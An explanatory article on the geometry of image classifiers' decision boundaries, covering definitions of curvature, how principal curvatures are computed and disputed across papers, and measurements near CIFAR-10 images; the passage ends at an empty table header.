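# Are the decision boundaries of image classifiers flat or curved?

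## What a decision boundary is, and three meanings of flat

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". The best ones of the past decade or so are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in those steps using many labelled pictures. The network gives a label to every possible picture, so it divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between these regions. Whether it is flat or curved near real photographs matters in practice, because an attacker can work out the shortest way across a nearly flat surface from a single direction but has to search for it if the surface bends.

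### Images as points, scores and the surface between labels

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its colour values. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the space has 3,072 dimensions. The values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The distance between two photographs is the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. An all-black picture is about 55.4 from an all-white one. A distance of 0.1, spread evenly over the whole picture, changes each value by about 0.0018, which is less than half of the smallest brightness step (1/255) that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

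*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the boundary using the network's class scores. For an image x, the network computes one score per class and assigns the label with the highest score. F(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. It is positive where the correct class scores higher and negative where the rival does, and the boundary between the two is the set of points where F = 0. With ten classes, such a tie separates the two labels only where no other class scores higher. F = 0 is one equation in 3,072 unknowns, so its solutions form a surface of 3,071 dimensions, just as one equation in three unknowns gives an ordinary two-dimensional surface.

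The gradient of F is the list of rates at which F changes as each colour value changes. At a boundary point, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface, because F stays at zero along the surface and changes fastest straight across it. The gradient's direction is called the normal direction, and the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it, which run along the surface, are the tangent directions. The shortest line from an image to the boundary also meets the surface at a right angle, and its length is the margin, r. In the simplest case, F is a linear function plus a constant, F(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is then a plane with normal w, and the margin of a correctly classified image is F(x) divided by the length of w.

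Margins are short. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy fell from 95.25% to 51.43% with changes of length up to 0.1, and to 1.91% with changes up to 0.25. So 0.1 is a reasonable estimate of a typical margin. If anything, it is too large, because the attack can miss a closer point on the boundary.

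A network applies activation functions between its other arithmetic steps. Without them, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the other steps are all linear, a ReLU network is piecewise linear: as long as no unit switches between on and off, the output is a linear function of the image plus a constant. Each part of input space where this holds is called a linear region. Smooth activation functions don't have ReLU's corner at zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The exponential linear unit, or ELU, equals z above zero and, in its usual form, e^z − 1 below it. In practice, smooth functions may differ less from ReLU than their formulas suggest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining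 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that designers favour ReLU because near-linear units are easy to optimise, and that they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the near-linear middle of the curve.

### Adversarial examples and the dispute over linearity

Most of the interest in these surfaces goes back to a discovery that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and on every network they studied they found a barely visible one for each image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deliberate changes averaging 0.063 per pixel reduced a small sigmoid network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for a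 person to read, but about half still received the right label.

The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, which repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and trains it on them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used an early form that gave equal weight to each clean image and its altered copy, and it cut one type of MNIST network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes a later form, which minimises the worst loss that any change within a fixed distance can cause. A network trained without adversarial examples is called "naturally trained". Adversarial training can greatly increase the margin. The adversarially trained counterpart of the CIFAR-10 network above had an accuracy of 90.83% on unaltered images and 65.4% against changes of length 0.5, where the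 naturally trained network's accuracy was zero.

It was unclear from the start why adversarial examples exist, and Szegedy and colleagues offered more of a picture than a theory. They called a network's output a highly non-linear function of its input, and they imagined adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit, but that were as dense as the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a toy classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier will almost certainly pass any test on randomly drawn numbers, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every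 number. Its boundary is extremely far from flat, and Tanay and Griffin saw no mechanism that would make a network learn one like it.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued the opposite, that networks are too linear rather than too non-linear. Serban and colleagues considered the question unsettled in 2020, and *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) still lists both "too nonlinear" and "too linear" among the proposed explanations. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to an image throughout a large continuous set of directions, which is evidence against isolated pockets. But a broad, continuous surface can still bend, so this finding does not show that the boundary is flat. The answer also depends on what "flat" means, and researchers have used the word for at least three properties.

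### Zero curvature, flat facets, and flatness over a distance

In differential geometry, a surface is flat at a point if its curvature there is zero. The curvature of a plane curve at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016, *Robustness of classifiers*). A straight line has curvature zero because no finite circle is large enough to fit it. The same definition extends to a decision boundary, because a plane that contains the normal and one tangent direction cuts the boundary along a curve. The curvature of that curve can change as the plane turns to other tangent directions. For CIFAR-10, there are 3,071 perpendicular tangent directions whose curvatures, called the principal curvatures, determine the curvature in every other direction. The boundary is flat at the point only if all the principal curvatures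 are zero. Their average, the mean curvature, can be zero where a surface is not flat, such as on a saddle that curves up by 1 in one direction and down by 1 in the other.

The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. In the convention of Paiton and colleagues, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image's side of the tangent plane and negative where it bends away. At the boundary point nearest the image, the radius of the fitting circle for positive curvature cannot be smaller than the margin, r, because a more tightly curved surface would have other points closer to the image. If r = 0.1, for example, positive curvature cannot exceed 10. Negative curvature has no such limit.

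A surface can also be flat in the way a cut gemstone is, with flat faces that meet at creases. The decision boundary of a ReLU network is flat in this sense. Inside a linear region F is linear, so the piece of boundary that crosses the region, its facet, is part of a plane. The curvature is zero everywhere on a facet and undefined at the creases, so measuring zero curvature at a point on the boundary adds no information. All of the boundary's bending happens at the creases, just as a regular hundred-sided polygon has straight sides and closes on itself by turning 3.6 degrees at each corner. The number and sharpness of the creases have to be measured. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem of zero curvature by using networks with ELU in place of ReLU, and they report that the replacement had little effect on accuracy. They call ELU twice-differentiable. Its second derivative actually jumps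 from 1 to 0 at z = 0, but the curvature still exists at almost every input. A more serious limitation is that their curvature values describe the smooth networks and apply to ReLU networks only by analogy.

For most practical purposes the useful question is how far the boundary strays from its tangent plane over some stated distance. This applies to smooth and faceted surfaces alike, but it has no answer until someone states the distance. Suppose the boundary has curvature κ in some tangent direction, so that the fitting circle has radius R = 1/κ. Move sideways by s along the tangent plane. The circle has by then left the plane by R − √(R² − s²), which for small s is close to s²/(2R), or κs²/2. With a margin of r = 0.1 and a curvature of κ = 1, the formula gives:

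| Sideways move s | Departure κs²/2 | Departure as a share of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.447 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 500% |

Every row describes the same surface. For sideways moves about as long as the margin, treating the surface as a plane gives an error of a twentieth of the margin. For moves of length 1, the error is five times the margin, so the plane is useless as an approximation. The value in the last row is also rough, because the formula holds only for moves much shorter than 1/κ. An exact circle of radius 1 would depart by 1, not 0.5, and a real boundary's curvature may change along the way.

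A curvature of κ = 1 means little by itself because it depends on the units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every length grows by a factor of 255 and every curvature shrinks by the same factor. The margin becomes 25.5 and the curvature 0.0039, though the network has not changed. The product κr is 0.1 in both cases. At a sideways distance equal to the margin, the gap between the boundary and its tangent plane is κr/2 times the margin. Fawzi and colleagues' results on random noise accordingly require an upper limit on κr, not on κ alone. A claim that a boundary has "low curvature" is hard to judge without the margin or some other length.

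How far the boundary departs from its tangent plane depends on the direction of the sideways move as well as its length. If the move has components along several principal directions, their contributions add up. For a move of length s in a random tangent direction, the expected departure is the mean curvature times s²/2. For example, a boundary with curvature 1 in ten directions and zero in the other 3,061 has a mean curvature of 0.0033. A random sideways move of length 1 then departs from the plane by 0.0016 on average, which is under 2% of a margin of 0.1, while a move of the same length along one of the ten curved directions departs by five margins. Tests of this boundary could therefore give opposite results depending on whether they use random or chosen directions.

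*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) formally defines flatness over a distance, calling it "locally approximately flat". The definition uses the tangent plane at the boundary point nearest to the image, and two planes parallel to it, one closer to the image by a fraction γ of the margin and one further away by the same amount. The boundary meets the definition if, within a distance η of the image, everything on the image's side of the closer plane keeps the image's label and everything beyond the further plane gets a different one. γ sets the tolerance and η the length scale. With γ = 0 the boundary is exactly flat within that distance, and if η is also infinite it is the boundary of a linear classifier. The surface in the table meets the definition with γ = 0.05 out to a distance of about 0.14. Meeting it out to a distance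 of 1 would require a γ of around 5, which is too large to be useful because the "closer" plane lies behind the image once γ exceeds 1.

The definition constrains the boundary only near real images. It suits ReLU networks because it doesn't require a smooth surface: any plane through the nearest point can replace the tangent plane. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) uses a similar local assumption, called the "flat decision boundary model", in which linear classifiers are the special case that is flat everywhere.

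Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used another definition of curvature that depends on distance. At each boundary point, they fit the largest ball that touches the point and stays inside one class's region, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature of the whole boundary is one divided by the smallest radius found anywhere. A single plane has zero curvature under this definition. If a class occupies a slab between two parallel planes 0.1 apart, every principal curvature of its boundary is still zero, but the largest ball that fits between the planes has radius 0.05, so the curvature is 20. Curvature values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

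### A flat boundary is not a linear function

All of this concerns the surface where F = 0. Local linearity is a property of the function itself. It means that the network's gradient at an image predicts its output near that image well. Logistic regression, for example, has a flat boundary even though its output is non-linear. It computes the probability of a class as the sigmoid of w·x + b. This probability is steep in the middle and almost level at both ends, so a gradient taken far out on a level end predicts almost nothing about the output near the middle. But the two classes tie where the probability is one half, which is where w·x + b = 0, and that is a plane.

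It is safer to infer a flat boundary from a linear function than the reverse. If F is exactly linear throughout a neighbourhood that reaches the boundary, the boundary is flat there. If F is only nearly linear, the boundary can still curve, and the same slight non-linearity curves it more when the slope of F is shallower. For example, if F rises by 0.01 per unit of distance towards the image, and a small quadratic term subtracts 0.005s² after a sideways move s, the boundary has curvature 1. Yet at s = 0.1 the quadratic term changes F by only 0.00005, which would be hard to notice in the scores.

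The distinction affects what an experiment can establish. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the scores of an MNIST network along a single line through an image and found them conspicuously piecewise linear. The plot shows how the scores change along a line that crosses from one label's region into another. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the boundary has 783 tangent directions, and the plot doesn't show how the boundary bends along them.

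## How to measure curvature at a point on the boundary

Measuring how the boundary curves along its tangent directions requires finding a point on the boundary and computing the second derivatives of F there. Both steps can introduce errors, and researchers still disagree in published work about the curvature formula.

### Finding the nearest boundary point

For questions about real images, the natural place to measure curvature is z, the boundary point nearest to an image x. Nobody can find this point exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples. DeepFool is a common choice. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it treats every class score as linear around the current position, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. With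 two classes, each step is −F∇F/|∇F|², where ∇F is the gradient of F. If F is linear, the boundary is a plane and one step reaches it.

When the boundary is curved, DeepFool still reaches it quickly, but the point it finds may not be the closest one to the original image x. Each step starts from the last position and ignores x, so nothing moves the search back towards x, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out. Other attacks can also miss the closest point by a wide margin. For one image in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), minimising the network's loss for the wrong label led to a point 0.494 away, while a direct search for the closest boundary point found one 0.178 away. Curvature measured at the farther point describes a different part of the boundary from the part nearest the image.

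Some studies don't need the nearest boundary point. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks with random weights, which have no training images. To find boundary points, they started from random inputs and minimised the square of the score difference until it reached zero. This method suits the study of random networks, but it gives no information about the boundary around photographs.

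An attack usually stops slightly beyond the boundary. Bisection finds a closer point by checking the label halfway between x and the end point, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Twenty halvings shrink an interval of 0.1 to about 0.0000001. The result is never exactly on the boundary, as *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) notes, but a small error matters little, because if F equals some small number c at the final point, the calculation gives the curvature of the neighbouring surface F = c. Fawzi and colleagues accepted a larger error of this kind to save time in a detector for altered images. They skipped the search and evaluated the formula at the image itself, assuming that the boundary was close enough.

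The shortest line from x meets the boundary at a right angle, so z can be checked by computing the cosine of the angle between z − x and ∇F(z), which should be 1 or −1, depending on the order of subtraction in F. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) proves that, under smoothness conditions, a DeepFool-type search converges to the boundary. The proof doesn't guarantee a right angle, so the method adds a projection step to bring the angle closer to 90 degrees. If the boundary were a plane, the path to z would be 11% longer than the shortest path at a cosine of 0.9, and twice as long at a cosine of 0.5.

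The straight path from an image to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, but the path to a farther point can too. For example, an image between two parallel planes, 0.1 from one and 0.3 from the other, has a perpendicular path to each. Curvature provides a second check, because positive curvature at the nearest point, at distance r, is at most 1/r. If the measured curvature is 20 at a distance of 0.1, where the limit is 10, a closer point must exist. Neither check can rule out a separate, closer piece of boundary in another direction. The only remedy is to run several attacks from several starting points.

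The first check needs adjusting if the search may only use pixel values between 0 and 1. Some pixels can end up at a limit, and the perturbation is then no longer parallel to the normal, even at the best permitted point. The comparison should therefore use only the pixels that are not at a limit. This matters most for MNIST, where most background pixels start at a limit.

### From second derivatives to principal curvatures

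The Hessian, H, is a square table of the second derivatives of F. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes as the j-th colour value changes. For CIFAR-10, it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns.

Suppose one moves a short distance s from z in a tangent direction v of length 1. The gradient has no component along v, so to a first approximation F doesn't change. The second-order change is s²vᵀHv/2, where vᵀHv is the second derivative of F in the direction v. To get back to F = 0, one has to move along the normal, where F changes by |∇F| per unit of distance. The boundary has therefore departed from its tangent plane by −s²vᵀHv/(2|∇F|), counted as positive towards the image. A boundary of curvature κ departs by κs²/2, so

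κ(v) = −vᵀHv / |∇F|.

The formula has a minus sign because F is the correct class's score minus the rival's. Fawzi and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which gives the same result if F is the rival's score minus the correct class's. They report a negative average curvature near natural images in the text, but count the same kind of points as positive in a table. These results agree if the text and table use opposite orders of subtraction, so a reported sign means little unless the order is also given.

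To get all the principal curvatures at once, let n be the unit normal, ∇F/|∇F|, and let P = I − nnᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by P removes its component along the normal and leaves the rest alone. The curvatures come from the matrix

K = −PHP / |∇F|.

An eigenvector of K is a direction that K only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an image with d colour values, K has d eigenvalues. The normal n is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, because Pn = 0. The other d − 1 eigenvalues correspond to tangent directions and are the principal curvatures.

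This agrees with the textbook definition. *Shape Operator PCA* (2026) defines the "shape operator" of a surface as minus the rate of change of the unit normal, and the principal curvatures as its eigenvalues. Moving along v changes ∇F by Hv per unit of distance. P removes the part of that change that only makes the gradient longer or shorter, because it doesn't turn the normal.

A small example shows why the projection is needed. Let F(x, y) = 2y + xy = y(2 + x). Near the origin, F is zero only where y = 0, so the boundary is a straight line. But the Hessian's two off-diagonal entries are 1, and dividing the Hessian by the gradient's length at the origin, which is 2, gives a matrix with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. After projection every entry is zero, as it should be for a straight line.

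Two differences in convention can make curvature values from different papers hard to compare. First, Fawzi and colleagues describe the principal curvatures as the non-zero eigenvalues of the projected matrix. Taken literally, this leaves out flat tangent directions as well as the normal. A cylinder of radius R has curvatures 1/R and 0, with a mean of 1/(2R), but dropping both zeros would give a mean of 1/R. The difference could be very large for a boundary that is flat in most directions. Second, *A Mean Curvature Approach to Boundary Detection* (2026) defines mean curvature as the sum of the principal curvatures, which for CIFAR-10 is 3,071 times their average.

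### The sphere, and a dispute over the formula

A sphere is the simplest test because every principal curvature of a sphere of radius R is 1/R. Suppose the correct class fills the inside of a sphere centred at the origin, so that F(x) = R² − |x|². On the sphere the gradient is −2x, with length 2R, and the Hessian is −2I. The formula gives K = P/R, with an eigenvalue of 1/R for every tangent direction and 0 for the normal. If the image is outside the sphere, F changes sign and the curvatures become −1/R. (Poole and colleagues say that a positive value means bending towards the gradient. Their formula has no minus sign, so on the sphere it gives the opposite.)

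Paiton and colleagues used this test to argue that earlier formulas were wrong. They computed the curvature of spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, with radii of 0.1, 1 and 10, and reported the average absolute difference from 1/R. Their own method was exact to within rounding. The formula of Poole and colleagues, which is K without the minus sign, had errors of up to 5. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, had errors of up to 150,000. The thesis formula differs from Poole's only in the projector, I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which uses the gradient itself instead of the unit normal.

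The reported errors follow a pattern:

| Dimension d | Radius R | Reported error, unit normal | 1/(dR) | Reported error, raw gradient | \|(1 − 4dR²)² − 1\|/(dR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31,000 | 31,920 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 79,000 | 79,920 |
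| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 152 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 150,000 | 159,920 |

In all nine rows, the error for the unit-normal formula equals 1/(dR), which is the error produced by the zero along the normal. The formula returns d eigenvalues, of which d − 1 equal 1/R and contribute no error. The remaining one is 0, which differs from 1/R by 1/R, and dividing by d gives 1/(dR). Paiton and colleagues explain that they averaged over every number each formula returned because all of them should equal 1/R, but the eigenvalue along the normal should not. Poole and colleagues count only N − 1 principal curvatures in N dimensions, so they never claimed that this eigenvalue was a principal curvature. With the zero removed, their formula has no error on the sphere in any row.

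Projecting the Hessian and describing the boundary as a graph give the same curvatures, although Paiton and colleagues also argue in general terms that projection can't give the right ones and that a graph is necessary. Their method solves F = 0 for one coordinate as a function g of the others and computes the curvature from the derivatives of g. If one first rotates the axes so that the solved coordinate runs along the normal, the slopes of g are zero at z, and its second derivatives are those of F in the tangent directions divided by −|∇F|, which are the entries of K. Paiton and colleagues state the same relation in an earlier step of their derivation, with the Hessian of F divided by the length of its gradient.

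The other projector, I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, is wrong, at least as printed, because it is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. Otherwise it leaves tangent directions unchanged but multiplies the normal by 1 − |∇F|². On the sphere, this again makes only the eigenvalue along the normal wrong. The last column of the table gives the expected error if |∇F|² = 4dR², and it matches all nine reported values when truncated rather than rounded. The function printed in the paper has |∇F|² = 4R², which would give an error of 4 in the second row, not 24. The code may have multiplied F by √d, which would leave the sphere unchanged.

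On other surfaces, the error can also affect the tangent directions. In the straight-line example above, the gradient has length 2, so the faulty projector multiplies the normal by −3. The resulting "curvatures" are 1.5 and −1.5, so discarding one still leaves a wrong value. Fawzi and colleagues may well have computed the curvatures correctly, since they describe P as the projection onto the tangent space and their formula for the curvature in a single direction doesn't use P. Only their code could confirm this. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the values in the earlier papers may be correct for the cases studied.

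The sphere test is also too easy to validate the new method, because it can't detect a wrong index in one term of the printed formula for the second derivatives of g. The entry for coordinates i and j should combine the slope along i with a mixed derivative involving j, and the slope along j with a mixed derivative involving i. The printed version uses the derivative involving j both times, so the resulting table isn't symmetric, although a table of second derivatives must be. The error has no effect on the sphere, where all the mixed derivatives are zero, or when the axes are aligned with the normal. Whether it affected any measurement depends on what the code does.

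A better test is to multiply the sphere's F by a positive function such as e^(a·x), where a is a fixed vector. This doesn't move the surface, so every curvature must still be 1/R, but it adds mixed terms to the Hessian. In three or more dimensions, at a point chosen at random, the test would expose both the faulty projector and the wrong index.

### Curvature without the whole matrix

For CIFAR-10, the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, which a computer can store easily. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its Hessian has nearly 23 billion entries and takes up about 90 gigabytes in single precision. However, one rarely needs the full matrix. Software can compute the product Hv, which is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, directly from the network with about as much computation as a few gradients. To multiply a vector by K, one removes its normal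 component, computes the Hessian-vector product, removes the normal component of the result, and divides by −|∇F|.

Repeatedly multiplying a random tangent vector by K and rescaling it to length 1 turns it toward the most strongly curved direction. If the two largest curvatures are 2 and 1, ten rounds increase the vector's component in the first direction relative to the second by a factor of 1,024. This method finds the curvature with the largest absolute value, so if the extremes are −5 and 3, it finds −5. Adding 5 to every eigenvalue changes the extremes to 0 and 8, and a second run in the tangent plane then finds 8, which corresponds to the original 3.

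The mean curvature takes even less computation. Fawzi and colleagues estimate it by drawing random vectors v of length 1 and averaging vᵀKv. They give the expected value as the sum of the principal curvatures divided by d − 1. The divisor should be d, because a random vector also has a component along the normal, but for CIFAR-10 the difference is only 0.03%.

Sampling noise is a bigger concern, especially if positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel. For the earlier example of a boundary with curvature 1 in ten directions and zero in the rest, one random vector estimates the mean with a typical error of 45%, and a hundred vectors reduce that to 4.5%. If the boundary instead has curvature −1 in ten directions, 1 in nine and zero in the rest, the mean is −0.0003. Even the sign of the estimate is then doubtful with fewer than about 150 vectors, the number needed for the estimate to be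 typically two standard errors from zero.

Researchers also measure curvature within a chosen set of directions, such as those in which the boundary is closest. If the columns of a matrix Q are k perpendicular tangent directions of length 1, then QᵀKQ is a k × k matrix, and computing it requires only k Hessian-vector products. Paiton and colleagues call this operation a "subspace pullback" and applied it to ten directions per image. The eigenvalues of QᵀKQ always lie between the smallest and largest principal curvatures. They are principal curvatures themselves only if the chosen directions line up with the principal ones.

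A two-dimensional picture of the boundary shows the curve where a flat slice cuts it. That curve has curvature κ(v) only if the slice contains the normal, and otherwise it bends more. For example, a plane that passes 0.8 from the centre of a sphere of radius 1 cuts it in a circle of radius 0.6, which has a curvature of 1.67 instead of 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the normal is nearly perpendicular to a randomly oriented slice, so the curve typically bends about 39 times as much as the boundary does in the same tangent direction.

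### How clipping destroys right angles

The matrix QᵀKQ gives correct curvatures only if the columns of Q are perpendicular, and clipping can change the angles between them. Many programs clip an image after adding a perturbation, replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.5 and 0.9, and the perpendicular changes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are each added to it. The first change would raise the second pixel to 1.2, which clipping reduces to 1, so the change becomes (0.3, 0.1). The angle between the two changes falls from 90 degrees to 63.

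Paiton and colleagues checked how clipping affected two earlier studies, both of which clipped images before passing them to the network. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) had estimated how many perpendicular directions lead to adversarial examples, and He, Li and Song (2018) had measured the distance to the boundary along 784 directions meant to span MNIST's whole input space. Across 100 MNIST images, Paiton and colleagues found no pair of directions in either study that was still perpendicular after clipping. The first study's count of dimensions is therefore based on directions that overlap, and the directions in the second don't cover the space evenly.

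The overlap creates false differences in curvature. On a sphere of radius R, two tangent directions 63 degrees apart would give curvatures of about 1.45/R and 0.55/R, when both should be 1/R. If B is the matrix whose columns are the overlapping directions, multiplying BᵀKB on the left by the inverse of BᵀB corrects the error. *Shape Operator PCA* gives the general form of this correction. The correction fixes the calculation but doesn't recover the directions that the experimenter meant to study.

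Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by constraining their search to stay within the pixel limits and keep the directions at right angles. For their distance measurements, they also sampled random directions between the ones they had found, and dropped any in which the boundary lay outside the permitted range. At least 40% of the directions remained for the naturally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Dropping directions avoids distorting the geometry, but the remaining ones are no longer a random sample.

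### ReLU networks and the size of the step

K is zero on the facets of a ReLU network. One way to avoid this is to use a smooth activation function. Paiton and colleagues trained their ELU networks from scratch, while Poole and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped function, in their random networks. Paiton and colleagues report that Golden and colleagues (2019) swapped the activation function without retraining. That keeps the original weights, but the new network computes a somewhat different function, so its boundary may differ.

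The alternative is to keep the original network and compare its gradients at two points a finite distance apart. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) approximate the product of the Hessian and a vector v by subtracting the gradient at x from the gradient at x + hv and dividing by h. They consider the finite step an advantage because the exact second derivatives of a piecewise linear network capture only irrelevant local detail.

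The step h sets the scale of the measurement. Suppose F has a gradient of length 1, and along some tangent direction there is a crease every 0.05 that turns the gradient by 0.01 radians, always in the same direction. With h = 0.01, four steps in five cross no crease and give a curvature of 0, while one in five crosses a crease and gives 1. With h = 1, the step crosses 20 creases, the gradient turns by 0.2 radians, and the curvature is close to 0.2. Short steps from many starting points also average 0.2, but no single measurement is close to that. If the creases turned the gradient alternately left and right, the long step would give almost zero.

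A curvature obtained this way should be reported with its step size and the units of that step. In a training method that penalises curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used steps of up to 1.5 with pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.0059, about a seventeenth of a typical CIFAR-10 margin of 0.1, so the result may be a poor guide to how the boundary bends over a whole margin. With a finite step, doubling v also need not double the change in the gradient, so the results don't come from any single matrix, and eigenvalues computed from them describe the surface only approximately.

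### The Hessian of the loss measures something else

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied their method to the training loss, not to F. Their "curvature profile" lists the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at a test image. For CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 entries, while the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures. The profile describes the loss around the image, which is some distance from the boundary.

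Multiplying every class score by 10 changes the curvature of the loss but not the curvature of the boundary. No label changes, so the boundary stays where it is, and K stays the same because H and |∇F| both grow tenfold. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−F)). If F is linear with a gradient of length 1, the boundary is a plane, yet the loss's Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0.25 there. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises that eigenvalue to 25. At an image where F was 5, the same change lowers the eigenvalue from 0.0066 to practically zero.

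The loss also curves inside a linear region of a ReLU network, where the Hessian of F is zero, because the logarithm and exponential in the loss are nonlinear. If a change in training reduces the loss's Hessian at an image, it may have flattened the boundary, changed the size of the scores, or both. Measuring K at the nearest boundary point distinguishes these two effects.

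## What measurements near real images have found

Near CIFAR-10 photographs, the decision boundary is almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Two groups have measured this directly, using different networks and methods. Both also found that in naturally trained networks the boundary bends away from the image more than towards it, although this may be partly due to how they chose their measuring points.

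### A few strongly curved directions

The earlier measurement comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in a 2017 preprint and its 2018 conference version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. They studied two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and NiN ("Network in Network"). For each of 1,000 randomly chosen validation images, they searched for the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there, then averaged the resulting profiles. In both networks, the large majority of principal curvatures were approximately zero. The few others were both positive and negative, with more weight on the negative side. They report the values only in a plot and don't give a count of how many curvatures were close to zero.

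Curvatures that look "approximately zero" on such a plot can still add up. Three thousand curvatures of −0.001 sum to −3, the same as three curvatures of −1, so the negative average could come from a few strongly curved directions or from thousands of barely curved ones. In both cases, a random sideways move departs from the tangent plane by the same small amount on average.

The preprint also leaves out which activation function the networks used and how the second derivatives were computed. If the networks used ReLU, the exact second derivatives of F would be zero almost everywhere, so the curvatures must have been computed using finite steps of unstated size.

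Paiton and colleagues measured two much larger networks with a smooth activation function, the 50-layer ResNet-50 and the deeper, wider WideResNet-70-16. They used a naturally trained and an adversarially trained version of each, with changes of length up to 0.5 in the adversarial training. To find boundary points, they searched for the shortest change that altered an image's label, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on, with each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For ResNet-50, they measured curvature on 50 correctly classified test images, five from each class, in ten of these directions per image. WideResNet-70-16 needed more computation, so they used only 10 images and eight directions.

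Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary is therefore saddle-shaped at these points, curving towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

The curvature was notably larger within the subspace spanned by the ten adversarial directions than within random subspaces. A few strongly curved directions would produce this difference if they overlapped with the directions in which the boundary is close. In the earlier example of a boundary curved in only ten directions, measurements along random directions would find almost no curvature, while measurements within a subspace containing those ten would find all of it. The difference agrees with the spectrum that Fawzi and colleagues found, even though Paiton and colleagues reject the curvature formula printed in Fawzi and colleagues' paper. It isn't a full replication, because Paiton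 and colleagues don't report what share of the curvatures was near zero.

They also compared boundary points between a test image and an adversarial example made from it with boundary points between two different test images. Mean curvature was larger at the points near adversarial examples. A measurement taken halfway between images of a dog and a truck may therefore make the boundary look flatter than it is close to either image.

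### Training, architecture and the size of the margin

Training changed the curvature more than architecture did. The adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries near adversarial examples and between test images, and the effect was larger near the images. The two kinds of training also differed more clearly in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 had similar curvature profiles when trained the same way, but the comparison used only 10 images for the larger network, so it could have missed a modest difference.

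Lower curvature doesn't necessarily mean a boundary that is flatter in proportion to the margin, because the margins changed too. Paiton and colleagues list the accuracy of both ResNet-50 versions against changes of various lengths in each of the first ten directions. Dividing each figure by the accuracy on unaltered images gives whole percentages, which are presumably counts of their 100 test images. The table shows how many of those images had a boundary within a given distance:

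| Distance | Natural training, 1st direction | Natural training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
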